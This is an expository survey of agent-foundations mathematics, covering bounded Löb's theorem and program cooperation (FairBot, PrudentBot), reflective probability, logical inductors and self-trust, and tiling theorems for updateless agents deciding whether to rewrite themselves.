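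Let □<sub>n</sub>φ mean that φ has a proof of at most n characters, and let p(k) be the statement that two FairBots with limit k cooperate. Their code implies □<sub>k</sub>p(k) → p(k) for every k. A theory that proves such an implication for every k also proves p(k) for every k above some threshold, by Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem. The theorem also holds when the limit in the box is another function of k that grows fast enough.

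The proof follows Löb's but must also track proof lengths. Let g(k) be a limit much smaller than k, and let L(k) be a sentence equivalent to "if L(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)".

1. Suppose L(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters.
2. By checking that proof step by step, one gets a longer proof that it exists.
3. From L(k) and the fact that it has a short proof, p(k) follows. If g grows slowly enough, this whole proof of p(k) fits into k characters once k is large.
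4. Both FairBots then find a proof of p(k) and cooperate, so p(k) is true.
5. Lines 1 to 4 establish L(k), with a single argument that covers all large k. Filling in a particular k adds only about as many characters as it takes to write k down. So L(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters.
6. By lines 1 to 4 again, p(k) is true.

So g(k) has to grow faster than the number of digits in k, as line 5 requires, but slowly enough to leave room for the checking in line 2. Critch also proved that two programs with different code cooperate if each cooperates when it finds a proof that the other will. Their proof-length limits must be large enough, and each program must allow longer proofs for opponents with longer code.

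Critch left the length of the proof in line 2 as an unspecified function of the length of the original proof, and estimated that the two would be roughly proportional for a well-designed theorem prover. Later work assumed that they were. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) instead proved a bound for one particular system, PA with two added symbols for the actions. In that system, the length is at most a polynomial of degree 16 in the length of the original proof. They also proved that the system can write k in about as many symbols as k has digits, and did without Critch's assumption that proofs may use abbreviations. They checked all of this in Lean, in about 159,000 lines written mostly by Anthropic's Claude models.

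The argument works even with a bound of degree 16 because it only needs to check proofs whose length is some power of log k, and every such power eventually falls far below k. This may require a very large k, since (log<sub>2</sub> k)<sup>16</sup> does not drop below k for good until k is about 3 × 10<sup>32</sup>. Checking may take much less computation than the bound allows, but the theorem shows only that a threshold exists, and gives no reason to think that a practical FairBot would be above it.

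PrudentBot fares worse when proof length is limited, because it has to prove, within its own limit k, that another search with limit k fails. Nobody knows whether such short proofs exist. Duclaux and colleagues show that PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot if it finds them, and otherwise defects against both. In their framework, all programs search in the same theory. If PrudentBot could add an axiom of consistency for its second condition, as the 2014 version does, it would probably have a short proof.

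They also settled what happens when FairBot plays CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns each program into the other and leaves the length of every proof unchanged, so the two must take opposite actions. Since no opponent can exploit FairBot, FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. Two CupodBots defect against each other once k is large, even though each cooperates by default. Their code ensures that they defect if there is a proof that they defect, and by Löb's theorem, such a proof exists.

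### Cooperating with a copy

LaVictoire and colleagues quote an argument for cooperation that Howard made in 1988, long before FDT. Two good students who work out the same sum will get the same answer. Likewise, a player whose opponent reasons as it does, in the same situation, can expect both of them to make the same decision. Each will then get 2 if they cooperate or 1 if they defect, so the player should cooperate. An FDT agent facing its copy reasons in much the same way, because its decision function determines both actions.

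FairBot also cooperates with its copy, but without comparing the payoffs of 2 and 1. Its code does not mention payoffs, so it would cooperate even in a game where mutual cooperation was the worst possible result. Löb's theorem favours whichever action the program takes on finding a proof, which is cooperation for FairBot, defection for CupodBot, and taking the $5 for the agent in the five-and-ten problem. A commenter on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* noted that Löbian cooperation in general works because it privileges one of the outcomes from the start. An FDT agent does compare the payoffs, but that requires counterfactuals that nobody has managed to define.

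The two approaches also suit different opponents. FDT's argument applies when the opponent's action depends on the agent's own decision function, which is clear for an exact copy but much less clear for a program that someone else wrote. FairBot needs only a proof that the opponent will cooperate, and it can find one even when the opponent has different code and uses a different theory. FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, while PrudentBot and an FDT agent both defect. The FDT agent defects because CooperateBot would cooperate whatever the agent's function returned.

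Critch imagines two FairBots running on computers in separate rooms and printing their answers at the same moment. What one prints has no effect on the other, so by CDT's standards each should print "defect" and get 3. But no program can get 3 from a FairBot, because a FairBot doesn't cooperate with a program that defects against it. If a CDT agent could choose which program to submit before the other program read it, it could do no better than submit FairBot. As in Newcomb's problem, it would build a successor that makes a choice the agent itself would not make.

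An FDT agent that meets a FairBot also has good reason to cooperate, since the FairBot's action depends on what PA can prove about the agent's function. But cooperating helps the agent only if PA can prove that it cooperates. PA cannot prove this if the agent uses the chicken rule to protect itself from spurious proofs about its own choice. A proof that the agent cooperates would also show that it will not defect, and the rule would then make it defect. A FairBot that searches for proofs in PA therefore defects against the agent.

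## Trust in terms of probability

The Löbian obstacle arises for a parent agent that acts only on proofs, but most decisions require less than a proof. In the register problem, a parent that assigns probabilities would only need to expect its child to be right nearly every time it is confident. A probabilistic counterpart of Löb's theorem might rule out this weaker form of trust too.

### Löb's theorem with a threshold

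The natural probabilistic counterpart of Löb's theorem replaces "provable" with "assigned a probability of at least 90 percent", or another threshold below 100. It would state that if a system proves "if I assign φ at least 90 percent, then φ", it also proves φ. In 2013, Stuart Armstrong observed that this is false for any system with modest knowledge of its own probabilities. Taking φ to be 0 = 1 gives a counterexample.

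1. The system proves that 0 = 1 is false, so it can prove that it assigns this denial at least 99 percent.
2. It knows that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1, so it proves that it assigns 0 = 1 at most 1 percent.
3. It has now refuted "I assign 0 = 1 at least 90 percent". A conditional with a false first half is true, so the system proves "if I assign 0 = 1 at least 90 percent, then 0 = 1".
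4. The system does not prove 0 = 1, so the counterpart fails.

PA cannot imitate line 2, because ruling out a proof of 0 = 1 would prove its own consistency.

Löb's argument fails at D3, the condition that whatever is provable is provably provable. With probabilities, a system that assigns φ a probability of at least 90 percent can be nearly certain that it assigns φ at least 89.9 percent, or any other figure below 90, but not 90 itself. The sentence L becomes "if I assign L at least 90 percent, then φ". Because of this margin, the twelve lines lead only to "if I assign L at least 91 percent, then φ", or some other figure above 90. This is weaker than L, so L does not follow. Armstrong also showed that the margin is unavoidable, because no coherent system can both satisfy D3 exactly and know that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1.

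This removes an obstacle but does not prove that trust is possible. The system can prove the conditional about 0 = 1 only because it never believes 0 = 1, whereas the parent needs to know what happens when its child is confident. Armstrong's argument also assumes a system that can describe its own probabilities without contradiction.

### Knowing one's own probabilities almost exactly

Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proved that such a system exists. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes their result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. A language cannot contain a predicate for its own truths, but it can contain a symbol P for the probabilities of its own sentences. The system obeys a reflection principle for all fractions a and b:

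if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

If the system assigns φ a probability of 25 percent, it is certain that this probability lies between 24.9 and 25.1 percent, between 24.999 and 25.001 percent, and so on for any margin, however small. It need not be certain that the probability is exactly 25 percent.

This margin keeps the system consistent when it considers sentences such as W, "You assign me a probability below 30 percent."

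- If the system assigned W 20 percent, it would be certain that the figure was below 30. It would then be certain of W and assign it 100 percent.
- If it assigned W 40 percent, it would be certain that the figure was above 30, and would assign W 0 percent.
- The only figure left is exactly 30 percent. A system that knew this exactly would be certain that W is false, which is another contradiction. With the margin, it is certain that the figure is extremely close to 30, but not which side it is on. It considers it 30 percent likely that the figure is slightly below.

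The proof that such an assignment exists uses a fixed-point theorem from topology and gives no way to compute the assignment. *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* explains that a contradiction follows if the system assigns probability 1 to the general statement that it obeys its own reflection principle. *reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* shows that the system cannot assign even a small probability to being coherent and obeying a version of the principle stated in its own language. A parent of this kind would have trouble trusting a child that reasons as it does, because it would have to rely on a principle that it cannot affirm, even though it satisfies that principle.

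Another odd consequence of the 30 percent answer is that the system gives some probability to its figure for W being below 30 percent, but probability 1 to the gap being smaller than every ordinary positive fraction. This is possible only in nonstandard models of arithmetic, which contain extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary whole number. According to *reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic*, Fallenstein showed that every coherent system that obeys the principle gives all its probability to such models.

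These extra numbers help explain why the procrastination paradox returns in this system, a result from a technical report by Fallenstein that MIRI's *New paper* (2014) mentions. As with reflective oracles, P can assign high probability to a later version pressing the button even though every version waits. It can even assign probability 1 to each particular version waiting, because it places the press at a nonstandard step.

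### A market in sentences

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents a method that a computer can run, given enough time, to assign probabilities to logical sentences. It treats the probabilities as market prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50 percent. The market sets new prices every day, while a theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proved sentences.

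Traders buy and sell at these prices. A trader exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. A market is a logical inductor if no trader whose daily strategy a program can compute in polynomial time exploits it. (Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the day's number.)

Garrabrant and colleagues construct such a market by combining all these traders into one, with budgets to limit each trader's losses. On day n, the algorithm looks for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2<sup>−n</sup> dollars, whichever sentences turn out to be true. The combined trader's total gain can therefore never exceed $1, so no individual trader can exploit the market.

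Many properties of good reasoning follow from this requirement. Prices converge, because otherwise a trader could keep buying low and selling high. If no efficient method predicts the distant digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. The daily version of W is "my price on day n will be below 30 cents", and its price approaches 30 cents. If the price stayed clearly below that, W would be true and traders would buy shares about to pay $1. If it stayed clearly above, W would be false and traders would sell shares about to pay nothing.

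An inductor also learns to trust the theory behind its theorem prover. Let f be any computable function, however fast it grows. If PA is consistent, an inductor for PA becomes nearly certain by day n that PA has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols. One could prove each claim in PA by checking every proof up to that length, but the inductor does not need to wait for the check. It can learn to trust a stronger theory such as ZFC in the same way. However, the probability it assigns to "PA is consistent", which places no limit on proof length, never approaches 1 or 0.

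If a parent's child will only read proofs of limited length, this is much closer to what the parent needs than anything PA can prove about all proofs at once. An algorithm that assumed every theory was consistent until it found a contradiction would also trust PA, but it would keep trusting inconsistent theories for a long time. An inductor learns to distrust inconsistent theories promptly if an efficient program can list them.

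### Trusting one's later prices

In the limit, an inductor's price today equals the price it expects on a later day, but this isn't enough for trust. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes a reasoner that assigns φ a probability of 50 percent and expects its future self to find out whether φ is true, then assign it 0 percent if it is true and 100 percent if it is false. The expected future probability is still 50 percent, so the reasoner meets the condition.

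The stronger property they prove replaces □φ → φ with a statement about confidence. Roughly, if the inductor learns that it will later assign φ more than p, it now assigns φ at least p. The exact theorem is:

E<sub>n</sub>[1(φ<sub>n</sub>) × I<sub>n</sub>] ≳ p<sub>n</sub> × E<sub>n</sub>[I<sub>n</sub>].

Here E<sub>n</sub> is the expected value according to the prices on day n, and 1(φ<sub>n</sub>) is 1 if φ<sub>n</sub> is true and 0 if it is false. I<sub>n</sub> is 0 if the price of φ<sub>n</sub> on a later day f(n) is at most p<sub>n</sub>, and rises gradually to 1 as that price goes from p<sub>n</sub> to p<sub>n</sub> + δ<sub>n</sub>. The sign ≳ means that any amount by which the left side falls short of the right shrinks to zero as n grows. An efficient program must be able to generate the sentences φ<sub>n</sub>, widths δ<sub>n</sub> and thresholds p<sub>n</sub>, and to compute f(n)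 in time polynomial in f(n).

Sentences like W make the band necessary. Let φ be "my price on day f(n) will be below 50 cents". If the inductor learns that the price will be 50 cents or more, it knows that φ is false and should assign it 0 percent. It is right to disagree with its later self, which assigns φ at least 50 percent. If it learns only that the price will be extremely close to 50 cents, it assigns φ about 50 percent.

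In the register problem, suppose the child runs the same inductor for longer and writes a pair only when its price for "this pair is right" is clearly above 99 cents. If the parent's self-trust held exactly, the parent would expect each attempt to be worth at least 0.99 × 20 − 0.01 × 1,000 = $9.80. Because doing nothing is worth $0, the parent would approve the child without knowing which pair it will write.

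But self-trust holds only in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues have no good bounds on how long an inductor takes to acquire it, and a parent that builds a single child on a particular day has no guarantee for that day. Someone could replace the prices with nonsense for the first million days, and the market would still count as a logical inductor. In a comment on *Working through a small tiling result*, Payor raises this as a problem of "grounding", because the parent needs a reason to think the probabilities are sensible for the safety question it faces now.

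### Whether the agent keeps choosing for itself

Self-trust is about beliefs, but an agent also has to decide who will choose its actions. Sam Eisenstat proved a tiling result about this decision for an agent that uses a logical inductor to choose between two actions every day. The agent's utility must be a computable, continuous function of the whole infinite sequence of actions. Continuity means that sufficiently late actions make almost no difference to the utility.

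Let B be any efficient program that prints a sequence of actions, and let k be a fixed number of steps. Eisenstat proved that, in the limit, the agent expects no gain from letting B choose its next k actions. He scales up the differences in utility over time because later actions matter less and less. Without this scaling, any two choices would eventually look equally good, and the result would be trivial.

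The proof works backwards. After following B for k − 1 steps, the agent would expect its own next choice to be at least as good as B's. Its expectations today match what it expects to expect then, so following B for k steps looks no better today than following B for k − 1 steps and then choosing for itself. Repeating the argument removes B's steps one at a time.

This requires assuming that the expected utility of "whatever I choose next" approaches the expected utility of the particular action that looks best, even after B has chosen some of the past actions. *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* gives a case where this fails for a causal decision theorist. The agent picks heads or tails and loses if a powerful predictor has foreseen its pick. Heads and tails each seem to win half the time, but "whatever I pick" always loses.

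The written exposition of Eisenstat's proof mostly discusses how narrow the result is. The most serious restriction is that the agent must be able to work out B's actions in advance, which gives up the Vingean principle and means that B cannot be as powerful as the agent or even react to what it observes.

Other difficulties come from the decision theory. The agent can calculate what a different action would have earned by putting that action into its utility function, but this leaves any forecast of its choice unchanged, so it takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. It could instead condition on its actions, as evidential decision theory does. But any particular long sequence of actions is very improbable, so small errors in the prices would become large errors in the estimates. The agent also gets little evidence about actions it never takes, which usually include rewriting its own code.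 An environment that punishes whatever the agent predictably does would give it a good reason to change.

Memory also causes problems. The traders need a record of the agent's past actions to find the sentences that describe its actual situation. If the agent will later forget something it knows now, it cannot simply defer to its later judgement.

The fixed number k is hard to remove. Each extra step requires another approximate equality to hold, and if the number of steps grows with time, the errors may never all be small at once. The exposition compares the agent to a swimmer who would reach a distant island by swimming steadily, but who stays on shore because the swimmer isn't sure of continuing at every stroke. Continuity also excludes the goal in the button story, because a press is worth the full amount however late it comes.

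*Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* tries to avoid the long chain by looking only one step ahead. It argues that an agent that maximises expected utility will keep choosing successors that do the same, under four assumptions:

- "Whatever I choose" has the same expected utility as the action actually chosen.
- The environment is fair, so that learning which kind of agent takes an action is not bad news in itself.
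- The agent can find out what a rival policy would do next and copy it.
- The agent trusts its future probabilities, including those that depend on what it will do.

The third assumption explains why an agent might keep its own design. Suppose the environment rewards a dance that the agent only half remembers, and a rival program contains all the steps. If the agent can see the rival's next move, it can make that move itself without handing over control. Otherwise, it has a reason to replace itself with the rival.

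The argument is fragile because it uses exact equalities that inductors reach only in the limit, and it fails if the agent sometimes acts at random to gather evidence. Without such experiments, however, the agent's estimates for the actions it avoids may be nonsense, as in the five-and-ten problem. A commenter objected that logical inductors do not satisfy the assumption about future trust, since they never become certain of some true sentences. The author replied that the assumption was needed only for facts settled in time, but later became less confident that it holds for every condition.

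### Arguments as evidence

In a market, arguments affect prices implicitly, through the traders' strategies. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) proposes heuristic estimators, which take arguments as explicit inputs. A proof checker gives no verdict on a statement until it receives a valid proof, but a heuristic estimator always gives a best guess, which further arguments can raise or lower.

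These guesses come mainly from presuming that two quantities are independent until someone points out a connection. Near 10,000, about one number in nine is prime, so one would guess that x and x + 2 are both prime about once in 81 cases, and that infinitely many such pairs exist. The same reasoning gives the same estimate for x and x + 1, where it is badly wrong, because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. A good estimator would accept the argument for x + 2 but revise its estimate for x + 1 as soon as someone pointed this out.

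An agent with such an estimator could treat the existence of an argument for φ as evidence for φ without asserting that φ follows. A parent could then give weight to its child's arguments without accepting □φ → φ, and could still withdraw its trust later.

This is still a goal because nobody has a suitable estimator. Christiano and colleagues list six properties it should have, such as respecting proofs and ignoring irrelevant arguments, and know of no estimator that has all six. Simple attempts fail. One takes the midpoint between the highest and lowest values proved possible. If A and B are each 0 or 1 and nothing more is known, it assigns one half to each of the four combinations. These estimates sum to 2, but they should sum to 1 because exactly one combination must hold. Even a good estimator would sometimes become less accurate after taking a valid argument into account.

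### Logic or probability

Demski has lost interest in the Löbian approach to tiling. He thinks probabilistic results can be strong enough and that their solutions look less like tricks. He also thinks an agent is better described as maximising expected value than as proving every action safe, and he would rather prove safety properties of the whole system.

He still expects reasoning like Löb's to matter for cooperation between agents, as it does for FairBot, but hopes to use a lemma by Payor instead of Löb's theorem. The lemma states that if T proves □(□φ → φ) → φ, then T proves φ. To prove it, note that φ implies □φ → φ by logic alone, so by D1 and D2, □φ implies □(□φ → φ), which implies φ by assumption. So T proves □φ → φ, and by D1 it also proves □(□φ → φ). By the assumption again, T proves φ. The proof uses neither a self-referential sentence nor D3, the condition that needs a margin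 when probabilities replace proofs.

A commenter on *Working through a small tiling result* suggested accepting a small risk of failure at each generation, with the risks shrinking fast enough to keep the total low. If the first successor fails with probability 0.1 percent and the risk halves each time, the chance that any successor ever fails is at most 0.2 percent. Payor agreed that a realistic agent may want such a guarantee, but he thinks whatever works with probabilities can also be made to work in logic, and that some pieces are still missing.

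The results so far favour Demski on self-trust, since an inductor has a general form of it that PA cannot have. They are less favourable on tiling, because Eisenstat's agent trusts itself over programs it can already predict, while several of the logical repairs let a parent approve successors whose actions it cannot foresee. The procrastination paradox arises with both logic and probability, which supports Payor's suspicion that part of the difficulty has little to do with which one is used.

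Demski has since shifted his focus from self-trust to trust between different reasoners. He sketched theorems for updateless agents in 2025. But according to *Abram Demski*, his mentor page at the research training programme MATS, he now prioritises agents that update on what they learn, because they more closely model what happens in AI laboratories. In his model, one logical inductor represents human scientific and philosophical progress and another represents AI progress, and he asks when the first should trust the second.

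The self-trust theorem concerns only an inductor's own later prices, so it does not answer this. Garrabrant and colleagues come closer with an analogy to the mathematicians G. H. Hardy and Srinivasa Ramanujan. Ramanujan produced formulas without proofs, and after Hardy had verified enough of them, he began to believe new ones before he could check them. An inductor learns to do the same with a source that states only theorems, provided that an efficient program could generate the same list. An AI worth consulting might produce claims that no efficient program could generate, and some of the questions people most want to ask it have answers that cannot be proved.

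## When an updateless agent leaves itself unchanged

An agent that trusts its own later probabilities may still want to change how it will act on them. Updateless agents, which choose the response they would have wanted to commit to in advance, seem not to want this. The usual argument is that such an agent already honours every commitment it would have wanted to make, so it has no need to bind or rewrite itself. *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents* repeats this argument and then questions it.

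As far as Demski and colleagues knew in March 2025, nobody had published a theorem on when an updateless agent leaves itself unchanged. *Understanding Trust* sketches several. In their definition, one agent trusts another if it does not prefer to modify the other when it has the chance. The two can be the same agent at different moments. Trust is relative to a set of possible modifications, so an agent might trust its later self when it could only install a minor patch, but not when it could install something much better.

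The theorems concern updateless decision theory (UDT), a close relative of FDT. In Demski and colleagues' version, a UDT agent considers what it would expect if it learned that it responds in a certain way, whereas an FDT agent would set the output of its decision function. Most of the reasoning does not depend on this difference.

### One response or a whole policy

Wei Dai's first version of UDT, now called UDT 1.0, chooses one response at a time. Let o be an observation, π* the agent's own policy, u its utility, and E an average weighted by its original beliefs. For the observation o, the agent chooses the action a with the highest value of

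E(u | π*(o) = a).

The condition means "I respond to o with a". The agent must not already know that this is false, because an expected value conditional on something impossible is undefined.

UDT 1.1 instead chooses the whole policy π with the highest value of

E(u | π* = π).

Dai made this change in 2010 because UDT 1.0 fails in some problems where an agent has to coordinate with itself. In one, an agent presses a red or a green button. The experimenter then erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is its second turn, and asks it to choose again. The agent gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. It knows these rules throughout.

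Suppose the agent thinks that its other choice will be green with probability q, whatever it presses now. Then UDT 1.0 compares:

- green: 10 × q
- red: 5 × (1 − q)

Green is better only if q is more than one third. If q is 0.2, green is worth $2 and red $4, so the agent presses red. If it reasons the same way on both turns, it ends up with $5. An agent using UDT 1.1 compares four policies, which are worth $10, $5, $0 and $0, and presses green twice.

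As with the two copies that saw different numbers, the agent can tell its turns apart, so UDT 1.0 has to guess its response on the other turn. If both turns looked the same, one output would determine both choices, and UDT 1.0 would press green.

Suppose the agent has a third option on its first turn, to press green and also rewrite its code so that it presses green on its second turn. Erasing its memory will not undo the rewrite. The new option is worth $10, while its best ordinary option is worth $4, so an agent that uses UDT 1.0 will rewrite itself. A theorem that such an agent leaves itself unchanged therefore has to exclude problems like this one.

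### The theorem for whole policies

UDT 1.1 has a very short tiling theorem. Any policy that involves the agent rewriting itself has an "effective policy" with the same outward behaviour but no rewriting. In Demski and colleagues' example, a robot modifies its own circuits with a soldering iron. Under the effective policy, it only pretends to use the iron, and later chooses to do whatever the modified circuits would have made it do.

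The theorem assumes that the world is fair, meaning that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. Let M be a policy that involves rewriting, and let N be its effective policy.

1. N involves no rewriting, so it is its own effective policy.
2. M and N therefore have the same effective policy.
3. By fairness, M and N have the same expected utility.

So for every policy that involves self-rewriting, some policy without it does at least as well. In the button example, pressing green and rewriting oneself to press green again is worth $10, but so is pressing green twice without any rewriting.

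The word "strictly" allows for an agent that is indifferent and rewrites itself anyway. A small penalty for rewriting would break such ties, and the theorem would still hold because the proof needs only that M is worth no more than N.

Demski and colleagues are not satisfied with this result. A single choice fixes every response, so the agent has already decided what its later self will do, and there is no separate later decision for it to trust.

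No powerful agent could work this way in practice either. With two actions and 100 possible observations, there are about 10<sup>30</sup> policies to compare. A realistic agent has to do new thinking in new situations, and the Vingean principle requires it to trust the result without predicting it.

### The theorem for separate decisions

UDT 1.0 is a better model in this respect, because it chooses one response while still uncertain about the others. Demski and colleagues first prove that it tiles under a strong assumption. They assume that if a policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of that policy's responses also looks at least as good as the agent's corresponding response. The effective version of the agent's policy is exactly as good as the original, so each of its responses looks at least as good as the agent's, and none of them is a rewrite.

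The assumption fails in the button problem when q is 0.2, as it should, because pressing green twice is better than pressing red twice, but green looks worse on each turn. Demski and colleagues call the assumption "bold and unjustifiable", since the agent trusts itself only because it assumes its decisions are good.

Their main theorem gives the agent more reasoning to do. Suppose the agent is responding to one observation and could make a rewrite m that changes its response to another. The formal treatment avoids any notion of time, but it is easier to call these responses "now" and "later". The theorem has five assumptions:

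1. Limited Self-Modification: a rewrite changes exactly one other response, and the new response is not itself a rewrite.
2. Fine-Grained Fairness: making the rewrite is worth exactly as much as pretending to make it and later giving the same response by choice.
3. Faith in Joint Argmax: some pair of responses, one now and one later, has the highest expected utility. The agent expects to do at least as well if its later response is "the later half of the best pair", whatever that turns out to be, as it would if the best pair were spelled out.
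4. Action Coordination: the agent is certain that the later response that looks best on its own is also the later half of the best pair.
5. Knowledge of Decision Procedure: the agent is certain that it will choose its later response by the rule of UDT 1.0, though it need not know which response the rule will select.

Let V(a) be the expected utility given that the agent does a now, and V(a, b) the expected utility given that it does a now and b later. Let m′ be the pretended version of the rewrite m, and let r be the later response that m forces. Each maximum over a covers only ordinary actions, not rewrites.

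1. V(m) = V(m′, r), by Fine-Grained Fairness.
2. V(m′, r) ≤ max<sub>a</sub> V(a, r), because m′ is one of the ordinary actions.
3. max<sub>a</sub> V(a, r) ≤ max<sub>a,b</sub> V(a, b), because r is one of the possible later responses.
4. max<sub>a,b</sub> V(a, b) ≤ max<sub>a</sub> V(a, the later half of the best pair), by Faith in Joint Argmax.
5. This equals max<sub>a</sub> V(a, whatever looks best later), by Action Coordination.
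6. This equals max<sub>a</sub> V(a), by Knowledge of Decision Procedure. The agent is already certain that it will do whatever looks best later, so adding this as a condition changes nothing.

So V(m) is at most the value of the best ordinary action, and the agent does not strictly prefer the rewrite.

The first three lines compare specific responses. The argument first requires trust at line 4, which replaces the later response with a description of it. From there on, the agent relies on how it will choose later and does not need to know what it will choose.

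An earlier version of the proof assumed that learning one response never changes which other response is best. The button problem violates this for every value of q, because the best choice is always to match the colour of the other choice. Action Coordination is less demanding and excludes the button problem only if the agent would favour red or is unsure which colour its own rule favours.

### Knowing how good an unknown choice will be

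Faith in Joint Argmax is the most important assumption. Suppose q is 0.5 in the button problem. The agent then values green at $5 and red at $2.50, so it will press green on both turns and collect $10. It still prefers to rewrite itself, because it estimates that the rewrite is worth $10 and that pressing green without the rewrite is worth only $5.

This agent follows the right rule and would make the right choice. It wants the rewrite only because it has not yet worked out that its rule will select green. Faith in Joint Argmax excludes such an agent by requiring it to expect the full $10 from pressing green now and then taking "the later half of the best pair". Only pressing green twice pays $10, so the agent must be certain that it will press green later.

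In other problems an agent can know the value of its later choice without knowing the choice. For example, the child in the register problem earns $20 whether it writes 2 and 6 or 6 and 2. But Demski and colleagues concede that their assumption almost violates the Vingean principle. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before knowing which move it is.

Demski's *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for people to work on tiling, makes a similar complaint about reflective oracles. With such an oracle, a computation can foresee the output of any computation, including itself, and it is easy to trust an agent whose every action you can foresee.

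The assumption is also one-sided, because an agent can satisfy it while overestimating its later self. The theorem therefore applies to overconfident agents as well as to those that judge their later selves correctly.

### Which worlds and which rewrites

Any tiling theorem needs some assumption of fairness, as Demski and colleagues point out, since the world could otherwise punish agents simply for tiling. But Fine-Grained Fairness rules out more than punishments of this kind. Suppose an agent and its exact copy will play the prisoner's dilemma on Friday, with the payoffs that FairBot faced: 2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 3 for a lone defector, whose partner gets 0. On Monday they are still identical, so if one rewrites itself to cooperate, the other does too, and each can expect 2. By Friday they will have had different experiences, and the agent expects their choices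 to match only 80 percent of the time. It compares:

- cooperating on Friday: 0.8 × 2 = 1.6
- defecting on Friday: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4

The agent would cooperate on Friday anyway, but it prefers to rewrite itself on Monday because rewriting yields 2 rather than 1.6. The payoffs differ because the early rewrite and the later choice give the agent different evidence about its copy, not because anyone punishes it for how it reasons. An agent that expects to change a great deal will often be in this position.

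An equally severe limit is that the theorem covers only rewrites that change an agent's response to one observation. A new method of searching for proofs would change its responses to countless observations at once. Demski and colleagues expect that they can relax this limit considerably, but not remove it for agents that learn. Such agents cannot learn from experience how good a permanent change is, because they will never have seen all its consequences.

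In their formal model, rewrites also always work as planned. Demski's *Understanding Trust Project Update* (2026) describes a second paper, "Communication & Trust", which drops this assumption. It gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's computation, instead of treating rewrites as a separate class of actions. Demski calls it an incremental improvement.

### What carries over to FDT

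The theorem for whole policies also holds for the version of FDT that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, which selects a policy. The proof uses only fairness and the fact that the agent picks the best policy, so it works whether the agent imagines learning that its policy is π or imagines setting it to π, as long as fairness holds for whichever one it imagines.

The theorem for separate decisions needs more care, mainly at line 6. Conditioning on something an agent is already certain of doesn't change its expectations. FDT would instead need the principle that setting an output to the value it would have had anyway changes nothing. This is true in Pearl's causal graphs, but whether it is true for the output of a mathematical function depends on the missing account of logical counterfactuals.

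One could also build FDT on conditional probabilities, and line 6 would then hold as it stands. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* recommends this for a separate reason. It argues that two realistic agents, whose decision algorithms are similar but not identical, reliably cooperate if they use conditional probabilities but not if they use counterfactuals. Either way, the theorem's other assumptions remain, so it does not guarantee in general that an FDT agent will leave itself unchanged.

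### When thinking takes time

The agent in these theorems can evaluate its original beliefs perfectly, however much calculation this takes. A real agent improves its beliefs by thinking, so it is hard to say which beliefs an updateless agent should use.

An updateless agent's earliest beliefs are a poor basis for choosing its policy. Demski and colleagues model limited reasoning with logical inductors, and an agent that always acted on an inductor's arbitrary first prices would be committed to nonsense.

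But an agent that uses its latest beliefs has a motive to rewrite itself. Suppose the predictor in counterfactual mugging uses a distant digit of π instead of a coin, and asks for $10 if the digit is even. Before calculating the digit, the agent wants to be an agent that pays. Once it has calculated that the digit is even, it sees paying as a pure loss. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes the same kind of instability, in which an agent knows what it will do after a calculation and would rather commit beforehand to doing something else.

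The ideal would be an agent that learns from its calculations except where ignoring them is an advantage. Demski and colleagues illustrate this with a version of counterfactual mugging in which the coin is biased, and every degree of bias is equally likely. The predictor lets the agent watch some practice tosses before the one that counts. If that toss lands heads, she asks for $10. What she does on tails depends on the version:

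- In version A, she pays $100 if the agent would have paid on heads after seeing the same practice tosses.
- In version B, she considers all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, and pays $100 with a probability equal to the overall chance that it would have paid.

If all ten practice tosses land heads, the chance of heads on the next toss is 11/12. In version A, a policy of paying in this situation costs 10 × 11/12, or about $9.17 on average, and brings in 100 × 1/12, or about $8.33. UDT 1.1 therefore refuses, as it does whenever the chance of heads is above 10/11. In version B, UDT 1.1 pays regardless of the practice tosses, because the predictor's forecast averages over every bias and the coin is fair on average.

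So UDT learns from the practice tosses exactly when the predictor's reasoning takes them into account. More generally, UDT behaves like an updating agent when its choice after one observation barely affects how likely the other observations are or how well things go after them. Demski and colleagues would like an agent to treat its own calculations this way, so that poor early beliefs would do little harm, but they do not yet know how to achieve this.

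Refusing to update can cost an agent money even with an ordinary coin. In *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, the predictor returns a week after her first request and asks for money again on the same toss. The agent still judges the bargain by its original beliefs, which give tails an even chance, so the bargain looks as good as before. If she came every week for a year, the agent would pay $520 over a toss it had long known to be heads.

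*Open-Minded Updatelessness* proposes a compromise that lets an agent revise some of its original probabilities without fully updating on what it sees.

Another idea is to use early beliefs only to decide how to use later ones. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, the agent runs a logical inductor briefly and uses the resulting prices to choose a policy for acting on the prices from a longer run. According to the post, this is unlikely to yield the insight one would want from a real solution. The method still depends on the early prices being sensible enough for the agent to choose a good policy.

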